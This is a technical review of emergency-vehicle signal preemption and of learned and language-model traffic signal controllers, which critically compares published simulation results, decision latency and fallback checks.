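Several separate decisions led to this outcome. In 1989 the state widened the highway despite the railway's safety concerns, which cut its distance from the tracks from about 80 feet to 45. For the signal's first few years, the pedestrian phase ran only when someone pressed the button, so preemption normally reached the green in 6 seconds. In October 1994, new controllers made the pedestrian phase automatic during the day, and the time to reach the green grew to 18 seconds. The federal manual of the time allowed engineers to cut pedestrian time short for a train, but the program didn't do so.

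State officials also misread the railway's setting, taking the 25 or 30 seconds on the dial as the minimum warning when the railway promised only 20. Two weeks before the crash, the railway turned the dial from 30 to 25 without telling them. For a train at about that speed, the change shortened the warning by only a second or so, but it shows how little the two sides knew about each other's timing.

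People had complained that the green was too short. Each time, the state's staff and contractors checked the signal against its program and found that it matched. The contractor had never inspected the signal while the 70-mph trains were running, and the NTSB found that he had not considered how much green remained before a train arrived. When the train hit the bus, a state signal engineer and the local police chief were in a parked car at the junction, watching the signal for problems.

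A hand-written rule can therefore fail in much the same way as a reward function. The equipment did what its designers specified, and the specification was wrong for that road and that train. But investigators could add up the rule's intervals and find the critical 12 seconds, which is an advantage over a trained network.

### What preemption has achieved on real streets

Summaries of the field evidence on emergency vehicle preemption are usually favourable. NCHRP's *Employ Emergency Vehicle Preemption*, a 2008 leaflet from a US highway research programme, counts the measure as proven and reports that response times fell by 14 to 50% in several cities. Studies of language models for signal control generally leave preemption out of their comparisons, although a city would probably consider it first.

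Many of the underlying studies are old. The Denver figure that FHWA still cites, a 14 to 23% reduction in trip time, or about 70 seconds, comes from a 1978 evaluation at six junctions and implies trips of roughly five to eight minutes. A 2023 presentation reported that the average delay per junction fell from 7 seconds to 1. At that rate an ambulance would have to pass ten signals to save a minute, which fits the Denver result reasonably well if each of the older signals caused a longer delay.

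The safety evidence is weaker. After St. Paul, Minnesota, installed preemption, crashes involving emergency vehicles reportedly fell by 70% (FHWA gives 71%). The source is a 1977 study by the city's fire chief. The CMF Clearinghouse, a federal database of how road measures affect crashes, lists the 70% in its entry *Install emergency vehicle pre-emption systems* (2009) but marks it "Cannot Be Rated" because the publication it relies on only repeats an earlier evaluation. The entry gives no margin of error, and NCHRP notes that it is unclear how much of the city had the system.

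Plano's fire department saw an even larger apparent improvement, from seven crashes at signalised junctions between 1981 and 1983 to four in the more than 20 years after preemption arrived. Preemption may not explain the whole drop, because cities tend to act after a bad run of crashes, which usually ends by itself, and much else changes in 20 years. It is reasonable to believe that preemption prevents crashes, since crews meet fewer red lights, but the 70% figure is not a reliable basis for planning.

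Some recent estimates of the benefit need similar care. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Results Suggested That the Knowledge of Detailed Trajectory Information Could Save* (2025) describes a system that predicts an emergency vehicle's route and changes the signals ahead of it. The system saved an average of 39 seconds in simulation, which the study converts into about 3,000 lives saved a year among Americans whose hearts stop outside hospital. The simulation added a flat five seconds for every red light, however long the queue. Travel speed rose by only 1%, so a trip would have to last more than an hour to save 39 seconds. Most ambulance trips to a cardiac arrest are far shorter and pass fewer signals.

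### Where to place the trigger

In the traditional method, the request starts when the vehicle passes a fixed check-in point and ends when it passes a check-out point just beyond the junction. Roy, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations*, point out that this fails when the queue reaches back past the check-in point, because the vehicle is then stuck behind the cars that its own request would have cleared. Newer systems that use radio messages often have the same weakness because they also start the request at a set distance.

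A shorter queue can also cause delay. Suppose the check-in point is 1,000 feet from the junction and 20 cars are waiting in the fire engine's lane. At two seconds per car, plus five seconds to change the lights, the last car crosses the stop line 45 seconds after the request. At 40 mph the fire engine covers the 1,000 feet in 17 seconds, so it reaches the queue before it clears. It should have sent the request from half a mile away. If the road were empty, though, a request from that distance would stop the cross traffic far earlier than necessary.

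A dynamic trigger places the preemption request according to how long the queue ahead of the emergency vehicle needs to clear. *Strategy Analysis and Evaluation for Emergency Vehicle Preemption and Transit Signal Priority* (Guin, Roy and colleagues, 2023) describes one that the same research group in Georgia had developed earlier. In simulation, it cut emergency travel times by 20% compared with fixed check-in points. The method needs live queue lengths, which ordinary detectors don't supply, so it assumes that enough cars on the road report their own positions.

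Roy and colleagues therefore trained a model to decide when to send the request, using data that signals already have. They simulated the evening rush hour on a 6.2-mile stretch of Peachtree Industrial Boulevard, near Atlanta, with 25 junctions on and around it. They tested 32 entry times for an emergency vehicle, spaced five seconds apart to cover the 160-second signal cycle, and ran each one with five random versions of the traffic, for 160 runs per experiment.

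For each run, they searched for the latest request that still gave the vehicle its best travel time. The search began with a request made as soon as the vehicle entered the network and one made at 1,000 feet, then repeatedly narrowed the gap between them. They later accepted times within about two seconds of the best at each junction, because saving the last second or two could require a much longer preemption.

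The model's inputs are the vehicle's distance, the time since it entered, the state of the signals and any preemptions nearby, and counts from detectors 200 to 500 feet before the stop line. It uses the previous 160 seconds of this data. Each junction has its own model.

Rarity caused trouble here too. In every run the answer is "not yet" for many seconds and "now" only once, so a model that never sends a request would be right almost all the time. Roy and colleagues got round this by having the model predict a score that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the need for preemption approaches. The request goes out when the score reaches a cutoff of 0.90 to 0.95. To choose among candidate models they used

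$$\text{score} = \frac{0.1 \times \text{FP} + \text{FN}}{\text{TP}}$$

where FP is the time with needless preemption, FN the time when the model should have called for it and didn't, and TP the time when it rightly did. Lower is better. Ten seconds of needless red for the cross street therefore count as much as one second of missing green for the fire engine. That is a weight, like those in a reward function, but an agency can read it and change it. Small neural networks did best at all seven junctions for which the paper lists final models.

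The table shows average speeds in the test runs. The last column converts each speed into seconds per mile.

| Trigger | Speed (mph) | Seconds per mile |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption | 31.4 | 115 |
| Fixed check-in point | 34.4 | 105 |
| Dynamic trigger | 39.3 | 92 |
| Learned trigger | 42.5 | 85 |
| Relaxed optimum | 41.6 | 87 |
| Fastest possible | 43.4 | 83 |

Preemption triggered at a fixed point saved the emergency vehicle about 10 seconds a mile over no preemption, and the learned trigger saved another 20. The dynamic trigger's advantage over the fixed point was about 12% in this study, less than the 20% in the earlier one. The dynamic trigger also delayed side streets much more than the learned trigger did. The learned trigger's total preemption time did not differ significantly from the relaxed optimum's.

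The learned trigger was slightly faster than the relaxed optimum it was trained to copy, so it probably requests preemption a little early. The published settings could explain part of this. In runs where no early request is needed, the score is supposed to level off below the cutoff. But at two of the seven junctions, the score's listed ceiling is above the cutoff, so the trigger would send an early request even in those runs.

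The best feature of the design is that the model cannot keep a fire engine from getting a green light, even when it is wrong. It can only make the preemption request earlier. After a missed prediction, the request still goes out at 1,000 feet, as in ordinary preemption. A false alarm causes some delay on the cross street.

These results come from simulations of one road at one time of day, and a new corridor would need its own runs. Roy and colleagues also assume that the simulated drivers behave realistically around an emergency vehicle. Drivers who pull over change how fast the queue clears, which is why Guin and colleagues had built a model of pulling over. Using the same control software that runs on the real signals, the simulation and the model together ran four times faster than real time on an ordinary desktop computer.

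### Getting back to normal

FHWA's finding that side streets usually recover within one cycle concerns a single average preemption. Coordination between signals can take longer to restore. Neighbouring signals on a main road share a clock so that a group of cars meets one green after another. Preemption puts a signal out of step with its neighbours, and the National Academies say it may need one to five cycles to get back in step, or about 3 to 13 minutes with the 160-second cycle in Georgia. NCHRP cites half a minute to seven minutes in the Washington area, with significant delays on busy roads at peak times. It also warns that drivers who wait too long at a red light may start to ignore it.

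The signal usually catches up by lengthening or shortening its phases. If it is 25 seconds behind and may change each 160-second cycle by up to 10%, or 16 seconds, it needs two cycles. A second emergency vehicle in that time sets it back again.

Engineers can choose what the signal does first when the hold ends. Xu (2021), in *Minimizing Negative Impacts Caused by Emergency Vehicle Preemption on Arterial Signal Coordination*, connected real controllers to a simulation of two junctions in Reno, Nevada, and compared five exit strategies. Setting no exit phase worked worst, especially for through traffic on the main road. Sending the signal to fixed phases worked better, and two variants with more flexibility about when to leave those phases had potential to improve on it. The best strategy kept the normal timing plan running in the background during the preemption so that the signal could rejoin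 it without a transition, which gave the lowest overall delay for all turning movements. Delay still tended to rise with the number of preemptions. The study covered only two junctions and one make of controller, so the ranking may not hold everywhere.

### Handing control back to a learned controller

A learned controller that picks each phase freely has no shared clock to rejoin after preemption, so it avoids the transition back to coordinated timing. It resumes with the queues the preemption left, and its performance then probably depends on whether its training included such queues.

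Suppose a cross-street lane receives a car every six seconds and releases one every two seconds on green. A normal 30-second red leaves 5 cars waiting, which take 15 seconds of green to clear. If a preemption adds 25 seconds, about 9 cars wait and need 27 seconds. Rush-hour training traffic already includes queues of nine. But a train that blocks the road for three minutes leaves 30 cars, or 225 metres of traffic, which overflows the 200-metre lanes assumed earlier. Beyond that point, the measured occupancy stays at 100% however long the queue gets.

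The pattern of queues after a preemption may be more unusual than their length. One approach is nearly empty and has had a long green, while all the others are full. A trained policy would usually have switched earlier, so it may rarely have encountered this state, even in heavy traffic. Policies that look back over several time steps also receive a history of phases that they did not choose. Junctions further along the road receive the cars released ahead of the ambulance in one large group.

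Preemption can corrupt the training data of controllers that keep learning after deployment. During preemption, the policy may select phase B while the signal shows phase A. If the training record contains the selected phase, the algorithm will attribute the resulting queues to the wrong phase. The record should contain the phase actually shown, or leave those steps out.

The simplest way to prepare a controller for preemption is to interrupt it at random during training, force a phase for 25 seconds or several minutes, and then let it clear the queues. Neither the reward nor the state has to represent ambulances. Training on crashes gave unreliable results in the tests described earlier, but the aftermath of a preemption is more like a surge in demand, where varied training helped. A cautious city could also run a fixed exit phase after each preemption and return control to the policy only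 once the queues are back within the range it was trained on.

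## Language and vision models that check or replace the controller's choice

Preemption helps only vehicles that can send a request, and only in situations its designers programmed. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to handle more kinds of events with *language models*, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that take a written description and answer in words. A *vision-language model* also accepts images, so it can check a camera image for an ambulance or a barrier. Training gives both kinds of model general information about ambulances and roadworks, which a policy trained on queue lengths lacks.

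In most of the published simulations, language and vision models cut emergency vehicles' waits by more than half compared with an ordinary learned controller. But they are slow, and part of the priority they give to ambulances comes from instructions the researchers wrote. Depending on the design, the model reviews each phase the policy proposes, chooses which controller to use, or picks the phase itself.

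### Reviewing each phase

In iLLM-TSC, the policy proposes a phase every five seconds. A program then describes the situation in words, including the junction's layout, the traffic on each movement, the proposed phase and any emergency vehicle. It sends this description to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, along with some traffic rules and an instruction to judge whether the proposal is reasonable. GPT-4 explains its judgement and either keeps the phase or names another. If the program can't extract a phase from the answer, it asks again. After three failed attempts, it uses the policy's choice.

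The description given to GPT-4 already includes the emergency vehicle, so the model doesn't have to detect it. A one-line rule with the same information could give the green to whichever phase serves the vehicle, but Pang and colleagues did not test one. They also report no results for their policy without the language model, so the tests don't show how much the language model adds. The fairest comparison is with EMVLight, which also takes emergency vehicles into account. The table shows average waits in seconds.

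| Connection | Controller | Ordinary vehicles | Emergency vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | EMVLight | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Good | iLLM-TSC | 16.4 | 11.5 |
| 20% of data lost, plus noise | EMVLight | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| 20% of data lost, plus noise | iLLM-TSC | 17.0 | 9.5 |

Some percentages in the paper's text don't match these figures. With a good connection, emergency vehicles waited 15% longer under iLLM-TSC than under EMVLight, but the text gives 13.0%, which is the same gap divided by the longer wait. Ordinary vehicles waited 6% longer under EMVLight, not the 19.4% given in the text. With a bad connection, iLLM-TSC's advantage for emergency vehicles was 27%, not the stated 35%.

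Emergency vehicles waited two seconds less under iLLM-TSC when the connection got worse. Worse data shouldn't help, so a difference of that size is probably due to chance. EMVLight's 1.5-second lead with a good connection may be due to chance too. The results suggest that a language model can roughly match a purpose-built reward without retraining the policy, provided that it receives the ambulance's location.

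ReasonLight gets that information from cameras. A vision-language model describes the view of each approach, including any emergency vehicles and blocked lanes, and a language model summarises the sensor readings. The language model then compares the policy's proposal with both descriptions and chooses a phase. The system accepts this choice only if the phase is available:

$$a^{*} = \begin{cases} \tilde a & \text{if } \tilde a \in \mathcal{A}_t \\ a^{RL} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

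Here $\tilde a$ is the language model's phase, $a^{RL}$ is the policy's, and $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the set of phases that the signal may show at that moment. For example, the signal cannot change phase before the current green has reached its minimum duration. If the language model picks an unavailable phase or gives an unreadable answer, the system asks again a limited number of times before it falls back on the policy's phase.

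Pang and colleagues did run this policy on its own, so here the effect of the added models is clear.

| Junction | Controller | Other traffic's wait (s) | Emergency vehicles' wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong | Policy alone | 11.51 | 13.22 |
| Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong | ReasonLight | 12.73 | 1.50 |
| Massy, France | Policy alone | 10.77 | 12.27 |
| Massy, France | ReasonLight | 12.93 | 2.53 |

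Emergency vehicles waited 89% less in Hong Kong and 79% less in Massy. Other traffic waited 1.2 seconds (11%) longer in Hong Kong and 2.2 seconds (20%) longer in Massy. The emergency vehicles' 1.50-second wait in Hong Kong has a margin of error of 1.81 seconds, so the exact size of the improvement there is uncertain, but the improvement is much larger than the margin.

In simulations without emergency vehicles, traffic waited 11.05 seconds on average under ReasonLight, about as long as under the policy alone, so the models probably caused few false alarms in these rendered scenes. With five emergency vehicles, the average wait for other traffic rose to 13.10 seconds, and the system overruled the policy more often.

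### Switching between two controllers

At each decision, VLMLight uses a vision-language model to describe every approach, and a language model reads the descriptions and chooses a mode. If the descriptions mention nothing unusual, VLMLight's policy picks the phase. If they mention an emergency vehicle or another abnormal situation, three further language-model steps choose the phase instead. The first regroups the descriptions by phase, the second picks a phase and gives a reason, and the third checks that the phase is available. If the checks keep failing, VLMLight uses the policy's choice.

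At Songdo, this cut emergency vehicles' average wait to 7.5 seconds, from about 22 under UniTSA, a learned controller. At Yau Ma Tei, the wait fell from 5.2 seconds to 2.2. Wang and colleagues say it slowed ordinary traffic by less than 1%, but their figures support this only at Songdo. Compared with the best learned controller at each junction, average travel time rose by 0.4% at Songdo, 4.5% at Yau Ma Tei and 5.4% at Massy.

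The ReasonLight and VLMLight papers report different figures for VLMLight at Yau Ma Tei, although they share several authors and use the same kind of simulator.

| Yau Ma Tei, in seconds | VLMLight, own paper | VLMLight, ReasonLight paper | ReasonLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 11.9 | 16.7 | 12.7 |
| Average travel time | 39.8 | 45.4 | 41.1 |
| Emergency vehicles' wait | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
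| Emergency vehicles' travel time | 13.5 | 32.0 | 25.7 |

Which system looks better depends on which results for VLMLight are used. ReasonLight beats VLMLight on all four measures using the results in the ReasonLight paper, but on only one using VLMLight's original results. The ReasonLight paper may have tested VLMLight with different models or traffic, but it doesn't explain the difference.

The largest disagreement is over emergency vehicles' travel time, where the original figure is the outlier. Travel time minus waiting time is the time a vehicle spent moving. In VLMLight's Hong Kong results, this is 11 seconds for VLMLight and between 22 and 34 seconds for every other controller. A well-timed green saves some braking and crawling, but it is hard to see how it could halve the driving time on the same short stretch of road. The newer paper's figures give 29 seconds for VLMLight, in line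 with the other controllers.

VLMLight's success depends mostly on how well it recognises vehicles. When Wang and colleagues replaced its vision-language model with a smaller one from the same family, emergency vehicles' average travel time at Songdo rose from 50 seconds to 76, compared with 70 under UniTSA, which uses no images. They attribute the increase to missed emergency vehicles. Other traffic also slowed down, probably because the smaller model mistook ordinary vehicles for emergency vehicles and VLMLight gave them unnecessary greens. Replacing the language models that choose the mode and the phase made much less difference.

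A city would therefore need to test recognition on its own cameras first. The published tests make recognition easier than it would be on a street, because the simulator has no variety of weather or lighting and no pedestrians or bicycles. An ambulance at night, in heavy rain or behind a bus would be harder to recognize than any that Wang and colleagues tested.

A system can also recognise a problem and still respond poorly. In the test with a closed approach at Yau Ma Tei, VLMLight could detect the barrier, but vehicles still waited 20.2 seconds on average, almost as long as under ReasonLight's policy alone and well above the 16.7 seconds under the full ReasonLight system. Pang and colleagues suggest that VLMLight had to infer from images and text alone which movement the barrier blocked and which phase served it. ReasonLight could match the barrier to sensor readings for each movement.

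### Letting the model decide

In *LLM-Assisted Light* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a language model chooses the signal phase. The system, LA-Light, gives GPT-4 Turbo tools, which are small programs it can call. Some return the junction's layout, the queues or the current phase, and one reports unusual situations such as a crash or an emergency vehicle. Another returns the phase that UniTSA would choose. After reading a tool's result, the model either calls another tool for more information or picks a phase.

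In one example, a crash blocks an exit road. The model rules out two of the four phases because they would send cars towards the blocked exit. Of the other two, it picks the one it did not serve last time, because the queues there have had no chance to shrink.

The tests covered a three-way junction, a four-way junction and a simulated network of 18 junctions in Shanghai. Emergency vehicles made up 1% of the traffic. The table compares average waits, in seconds, under UniTSA, under a language model without the tools, and under LA-Light.

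| Network | Controller | General traffic | Emergency vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way junction | UniTSA | 21.4 | 38.1 |
| | Model without tools | 36.6 | 9.9 |
| | LA-Light | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| Four-way junction | UniTSA | 27.2 | 40.2 |
| | Model without tools | 48.2 | 11.0 |
| | LA-Light | 31.5 | 10.4 |
| Shanghai | UniTSA | 79.4 | 98.6 |
| | Model without tools | 109.2 | 35.2 |
| | LA-Light | 82.8 | 17.5 |

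At the single junctions, the language model gave ambulances short waits with or without tools. The tools mainly helped everyone else, whose waits were 53 to 63% longer without them. This fits the idea that the language model handles emergency vehicles and the trained policy is better at ordinary queues. In Shanghai, however, the tools also halved emergency vehicles' waits.

The comparison has a gap, though. According to the paper's list, the model without tools did not have the tool that reports emergency vehicles. Yet it cut those vehicles' waits from 38 seconds to 10, so it must have received that information in some other way.

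With random roadblocks in place 10% of the time, general traffic in Shanghai waited 86.9 seconds under LA-Light and 97.2 under UniTSA. Emergency vehicles waited 23.0 and 70.8 seconds, respectively. LA-Light performed even better with failed sensors. When sensors had a 10% chance of failing, UniTSA's average wait in Shanghai was 103.0 seconds, compared with 79.4 in the emergency-vehicle test. LA-Light's average was almost unchanged at 82.6 seconds.

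The published examples are limited evidence that a language model can work around missing data, because the failures in them are easy to notice. In LA-Light's example, the broken sensor gives the lane's occupancy as −100%. In iLLM-TSC's, the missing queue appears as −1. A single line of code could catch either value. A dead detector that reads zero, as in the simulations described earlier, is harder to catch because the lane looks empty.

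Once the fault is known, though, the language model responds sensibly. LA-Light inferred from heavy traffic on the opposite approach that the unseen lane was probably full too, and gave both a green light. It also recommended sending someone to inspect the sensor, which a policy that can only choose phases cannot do.

Traffic-R1 trains a language model to be the controller itself. Zou and colleagues started with a model of 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small for a language model. The model learned by trying out decisions in a simulator with guidance from experts, and it can run on the kind of chips found in phones.

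Unlike the other systems here, Traffic-R1 also controls real signals. Zou and colleagues report that it affects more than 55,000 drivers a day, has cut average queues by over 5% and has halved the operators' workload. These results come from the team itself, and two of Zou's colleagues work only for the company PCITECH. The results are also averages, so they don't show how the system handles emergencies on the street.

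According to *OracleTSC*, existing attempts to improve language models for signal control by reinforcement learning have been unstable in training and brought only limited gains. *ProcessLight* (2026) adds that rewarding only the final choice of phase can reinforce faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right choice. Suppose a model mistakes a southbound ambulance for a northbound one at a junction where both directions share a phase. It still gets full reward for the correct green, and may repeat the mistake at a junction where the two directions have separate phases. *ProcessLight* therefore trains the model on each step of the reasoning as well as on the result.

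This also affects how far an operator can rely on the explanations, which many researchers present as a main advantage of language models. A correct phase with a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model read the junction correctly.

### Priority written into the instructions

Pang and colleagues describe ReasonLight as *zero-shot*, meaning that it handles types of event it was not trained on. The policy was not trained on the two types of event in the tests, emergency vehicles and blocked movements. However, the language model's *prompt*, the text it receives with each request, includes guidelines to prioritize serving emergency vehicles where possible and avoiding blocked movements.

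Pang and colleagues measured how much the instructions matter by removing them. Every version at Yau Ma Tei received the same descriptions, traffic rules and proposed phase. The table shows average waits in seconds.

| Version | Average wait | Emergency vehicles' wait |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Models with only a required answer format | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| With guidelines on priorities | 16.1 | 4.7 |
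| With guidelines and reasoning steps | 12.7 | 1.5 |

When given only the answer format, the models cut the emergency vehicles' wait by about two seconds but made the average wait 73% longer than under the policy alone. Adding the guidelines cut the emergency wait by another 6.7 seconds, more than half of the total improvement. Adding the reasoning steps, which require the model to compare the proposal with the images, the sensor data and the available phases, cut it by the remaining 3.2 seconds and brought the average wait most of the way back to the policy's level.

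iLLM-TSC shows a similar pattern. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 noticed the emergency vehicle but matched it to the wrong phase. When Pang and colleagues added a chain of reasoning steps, it took account of the vehicle but still tended to favour the movement with the most traffic. Only after they added hints about traffic rules and how to decide did it put the emergency vehicle first. With the older GPT-3.5, the full prompt improved emergency waits by about 64% over the shortest one.

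The middle version made the same choice as a policy trained on average delay, though for a different reason. GPT-4 had information about the ambulance and surely had some general knowledge of what ambulances are for, but it lacked a clear instruction about which goal came first. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old, and newer models might not need such an instruction. A city would want to write the rule down anyway, so that the ranking of goals didn't depend on which model it used.

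VLMLight's prompts also instruct the step that picks the phase to put confirmed emergency vehicles first and otherwise reduce congestion. They instruct the vision-language model to report special vehicles only if they are clearly visible. That should reduce false alarms, but it also makes the system more likely to miss an ambulance that is far away or partly hidden.

In some designs the priority is still a number. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating vision-based artificial intelligence and large language model for smart traffic light*, use an image detector to locate each vehicle and then calculate how urgently each phase needs a green:

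$$U_p = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is vehicle $i$'s distance from the stop line and $w_i$ its weight, which is much larger for emergency vehicles. The language model uses this index to choose the phase, with a trained policy as backup. In simulation, average waiting time fell by about 20% in the scenario with emergency vehicles.

The index has the same weakness as a weighted reward. Suppose an ambulance with a weight of 50 is 100 metres away on an empty approach, which gives its phase an urgency of 0.5. On the cross street, two lanes of 12 cars each, spaced 7.5 metres apart, have a combined urgency of 0.83. The ambulance's phase doesn't become more urgent than the cross street's until the ambulance is about 60 metres from the stop line, only four seconds away at 15 metres per second. A larger weight would fix this case, but it would also make every false detection more disruptive.

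An engineer who writes the priority in words doesn't have to choose such a weight, but does have to test the prompt case by case. Nobody can calculate in advance exactly when the model will follow the instruction, whereas an engineer can solve for the distance at which a weight takes effect, as above.

### How long the answer takes

VLMLight takes 11.48 seconds to reach a decision in an emergency at Songdo. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 172 metres in that time. ReasonLight averages about 4 seconds per decision, during which the same vehicle would cover about 60 metres.

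The junction must then run its clearance interval, which takes 5.2 seconds at the 70-foot junction used earlier. To leave time for both the decision and the clearance interval, VLMLight would have to detect the vehicle about 250 metres from the stop line, and ReasonLight about 138 metres. Any queue ahead of the vehicle would add to the time needed. LA-Light's simulated detectors reached only 150 metres, and a vehicle first detected at that distance would arrive in ten seconds, before VLMLight had chosen a phase.

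Wang and colleagues consider the 11.48-second decision delay acceptable because a phase in their simulation lasts at least 13 seconds, with 10 seconds of green and 3 of yellow. This argument works if the ambulance comes into view just as a conflicting green starts. The signal couldn't change for 10 seconds anyway, so the slow decision adds only about 1.5 seconds. If the minimum green has already passed, the decision adds the full 11.48 seconds.

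The stages take different amounts of time:

| Stage at Songdo | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Describing the images | 5.12 |
| Choosing the mode | 0.75 |
| Regrouping by phase | 3.87 |
| Picking a phase | 1.23 |
| Checking availability | 0.51 |

The first two stages also run in ordinary traffic, because the system needs a description before it can decide whether anything unusual is happening. The published procedure calls the policy only after these stages, so even a routine decision takes almost six seconds, longer than the five-second interval at which many learned controllers act. Running the policy immediately and letting the models interrupt it later would avoid this delay.

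Regrouping by phase is also slower than it needs to be. The step is worth keeping, because in a test it cut emergency vehicles' travel time by nine seconds compared with leaving it out. But the lanes that belong to each phase are fixed for each junction, so ordinary software could do the regrouping almost instantly if the vision-language model reported vehicles in a standard form.

The published waits probably leave out these delays. In VLMLight's procedure, the simulator carries out the chosen phase and then advances its clock by a fixed interval, however long the models took. ReasonLight's procedure has no step for the delay either. If the simulated traffic does stand still while the models run, the emergency vehicles' waits of 7.5 and 1.5 seconds were measured as if the models answered instantly, and a four-second delay is large compared with a 1.5-second wait.

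LA-Light may be slower still, since the model has to run again after each tool call. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could delay signal changes but give no timings. If each run took one second, a decision with six tool calls would take longer than a five-second step.

Better models and hardware will probably shorten these times. VLMLight's figures come from a server with five A100 graphics processors, which would be expensive for one junction. A small model such as Traffic-R1 avoids that expense.

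Another option is to use the language model before the emergency instead of during it. *SignalClaw* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to help write and improve control rules for particular kinds of event, and a dispatcher gives the emergency rule priority when it applies. The finished rules can run without waiting for a language model. In the three scenarios with emergency vehicles, those vehicles had an average delay of between 11.2 and 18.5 seconds. With an ordinary learned controller, their delay averaged 78.5 seconds in one of these scenarios and 95.3 in another, though that controller had trained only on normal traffic. As with preemption, somebody must still anticipate the event.

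### What the fallback protects against

Falling back on the policy protects against only a few of the ways these systems can fail.

| Failure | Does a check catch it? | What the signal does |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is unreadable | Yes, in iLLM-TSC and ReasonLight | Shows the policy's phase after repeated failures |
| The phase isn't available | Yes, in ReasonLight and VLMLight | Shows another available phase or the policy's |
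| The model misses an ambulance | No | Treats the ambulance as ordinary traffic |
| The model matches the ambulance to the wrong phase | No, if that phase is available | Gives green to the wrong approach |
| The model sees an ambulance that isn't there | No | Interrupts traffic for nothing |
| The answer comes late | No time limit in the published procedures | Changes too late |

iLLM-TSC's three attempts guard only against unreadable answers. Its published procedure accepts any phase that the program can extract, without checking whether the signal can show it at that moment. ReasonLight and VLMLight close this gap. Invalid phases seem to be rare, however. Removing the final check from VLMLight raised emergency vehicles' average wait only from 7.5 seconds to 8.1.

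The missed ambulances in VLMLight's test with a smaller vision-language model better illustrate the real danger. Emergency vehicles took longer to get through than under UniTSA, even with all the checks in place. A valid phase can still fail to let an ambulance through. It can even be unsafe, because the set of available phases reflects the signal's timing and may not show that someone is still on the crossing.

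Repeated decisions offer some protection. If the model misses an ambulance 10% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses the ambulance three times in a row is 0.1%. But the mistakes often won't be independent. A bus that hides the ambulance in one image may well hide it in the next, and a model that mistakes one camera's view of the southern approach for the northern one will probably do so again. With four or more seconds between answers, there may not be time for a third image.

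More attempts also take more time. If a language model needs two seconds per answer, three unreadable answers use up six seconds before the policy's choice takes effect. A time limit would be simple to add, but when it ran out, the signal would show the phase chosen by a policy that has no information about the ambulance.

Roy and colleagues' learned preemption trigger has a better fallback, because ordinary preemption still works if the trigger misses a prediction. A city could use language and vision models the same way, keeping transmitters and preemption for emergency vehicles and adding the models for closed lanes, failed sensors and ambulances without a working transmitter. As long as the models could not cancel a preemption request, a missed detection would leave an ambulance with a working transmitter no worse off than it is today.

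## Changing the controller's settings, past cases and instructions in words

When a language model approves or chooses each phase, a slow or mistaken answer directly affects the signal. The model can instead turn a report of a crash or an ambulance into a few numerical settings that an ordinary controller uses to pick the phase. The controller keeps using its old settings until the new ones arrive. Other designs give the model advice drawn from past emergencies before it decides. Both approaches have cut ambulance delays sharply in simulation, but in every test the model received a correct account of what was happening.

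### From an incident report to a setting

After a crash, a police officer may have to control the signal by hand. Wei and colleagues designed a "virtual traffic police" agent to do part of that job. It works with max-pressure control and with *model predictive control*, which uses a traffic model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Both methods need a saturation flow for each lane, and the agent adjusts these values.

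The process starts with a description of the incident's time, place and type, such as roadworks on lane 1 of the west approach. The system then searches a database of past incidents. Each entry links an incident to its effect on traffic and to the setting that an engineer recommended. To compare descriptions, the system converts each text into a list of numbers, $u$ or $v$, and calculates

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

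which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. A second search looks for entries with similar effects on traffic. A fallen tree and a broken-down lorry make very different reports, but both can close a lane and call for the same setting. Looking up relevant text before a model answers is called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

The language model receives the description, the retrieved entries, the junction's layout and instructions to reason in steps. It identifies the affected lanes, matches them to the controller's list of lanes and sets a value for each. It should give a blocked lane a lower value and a lane that an ambulance needs a higher one.

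A second call to a language model, the *verifier*, checks whether each lane's capacity changed in the right direction, whether the new values are strong enough, and whether only the affected lanes changed. If any check fails, the answer fails. The system stores the case with the verdict and the reasons so the model can use them when a similar incident occurs.

The verifier receives no traffic measurements, so it assesses only the model's reasoning, and nobody has checked its verdicts against what happened to the queues. In the published procedure, the controller uses the new values whatever the verdict, so a bad response still takes effect and the verifier can only improve the next one.

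### Incidents already in the database

Wei and colleagues simulated an hour of morning traffic at a single junction, using two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and ChatGPT-4o. The database held three reports of crashes and three of roadworks.

When a crash blocked a whole approach, the full system cut average delay by 14 to 24%, depending on the controller and the amount of traffic. When roadworks closed some of the lanes, it cut average delay by 4 to 10%. In one example, a model gave a completely blocked lane a weight of 0.5 or 0.7 without the database, and the correct weight of zero with it.

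However, the retrieved entries already recommended setting a blocked lane to zero. Both language models also produced identical delays in all eight of these tests, which suggests that they were following the same stored advice. An engineer could write that advice as a one-line rule. The model adds the ability to work out which lanes a report refers to, which is more useful if the reports come from many people who describe places in different ways.

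### An ambulance and a slow pedestrian

The database had no entries for ambulances or slow pedestrians, so these tests are closer to an unforeseen event. The table shows the average delay, in seconds, for ten ambulances that crossed the junction at regular intervals. The simple version gave the language model only the task and the event, without reasoning steps or past cases.

| Controller and traffic | Language model | No model | Simple version | Full system, first time | Full system, second time |
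|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure, heavy | DeepSeek-V3 | 97.6 | 65.1 | 5.2 | 0 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 97.6 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 6.3 |
| Max-pressure, moderate | DeepSeek-V3 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 9.1 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Predictive, heavy | DeepSeek-V3 | 50.4 | 65.7 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 50.4 | 47.1 | 28.0 | 5.4 |
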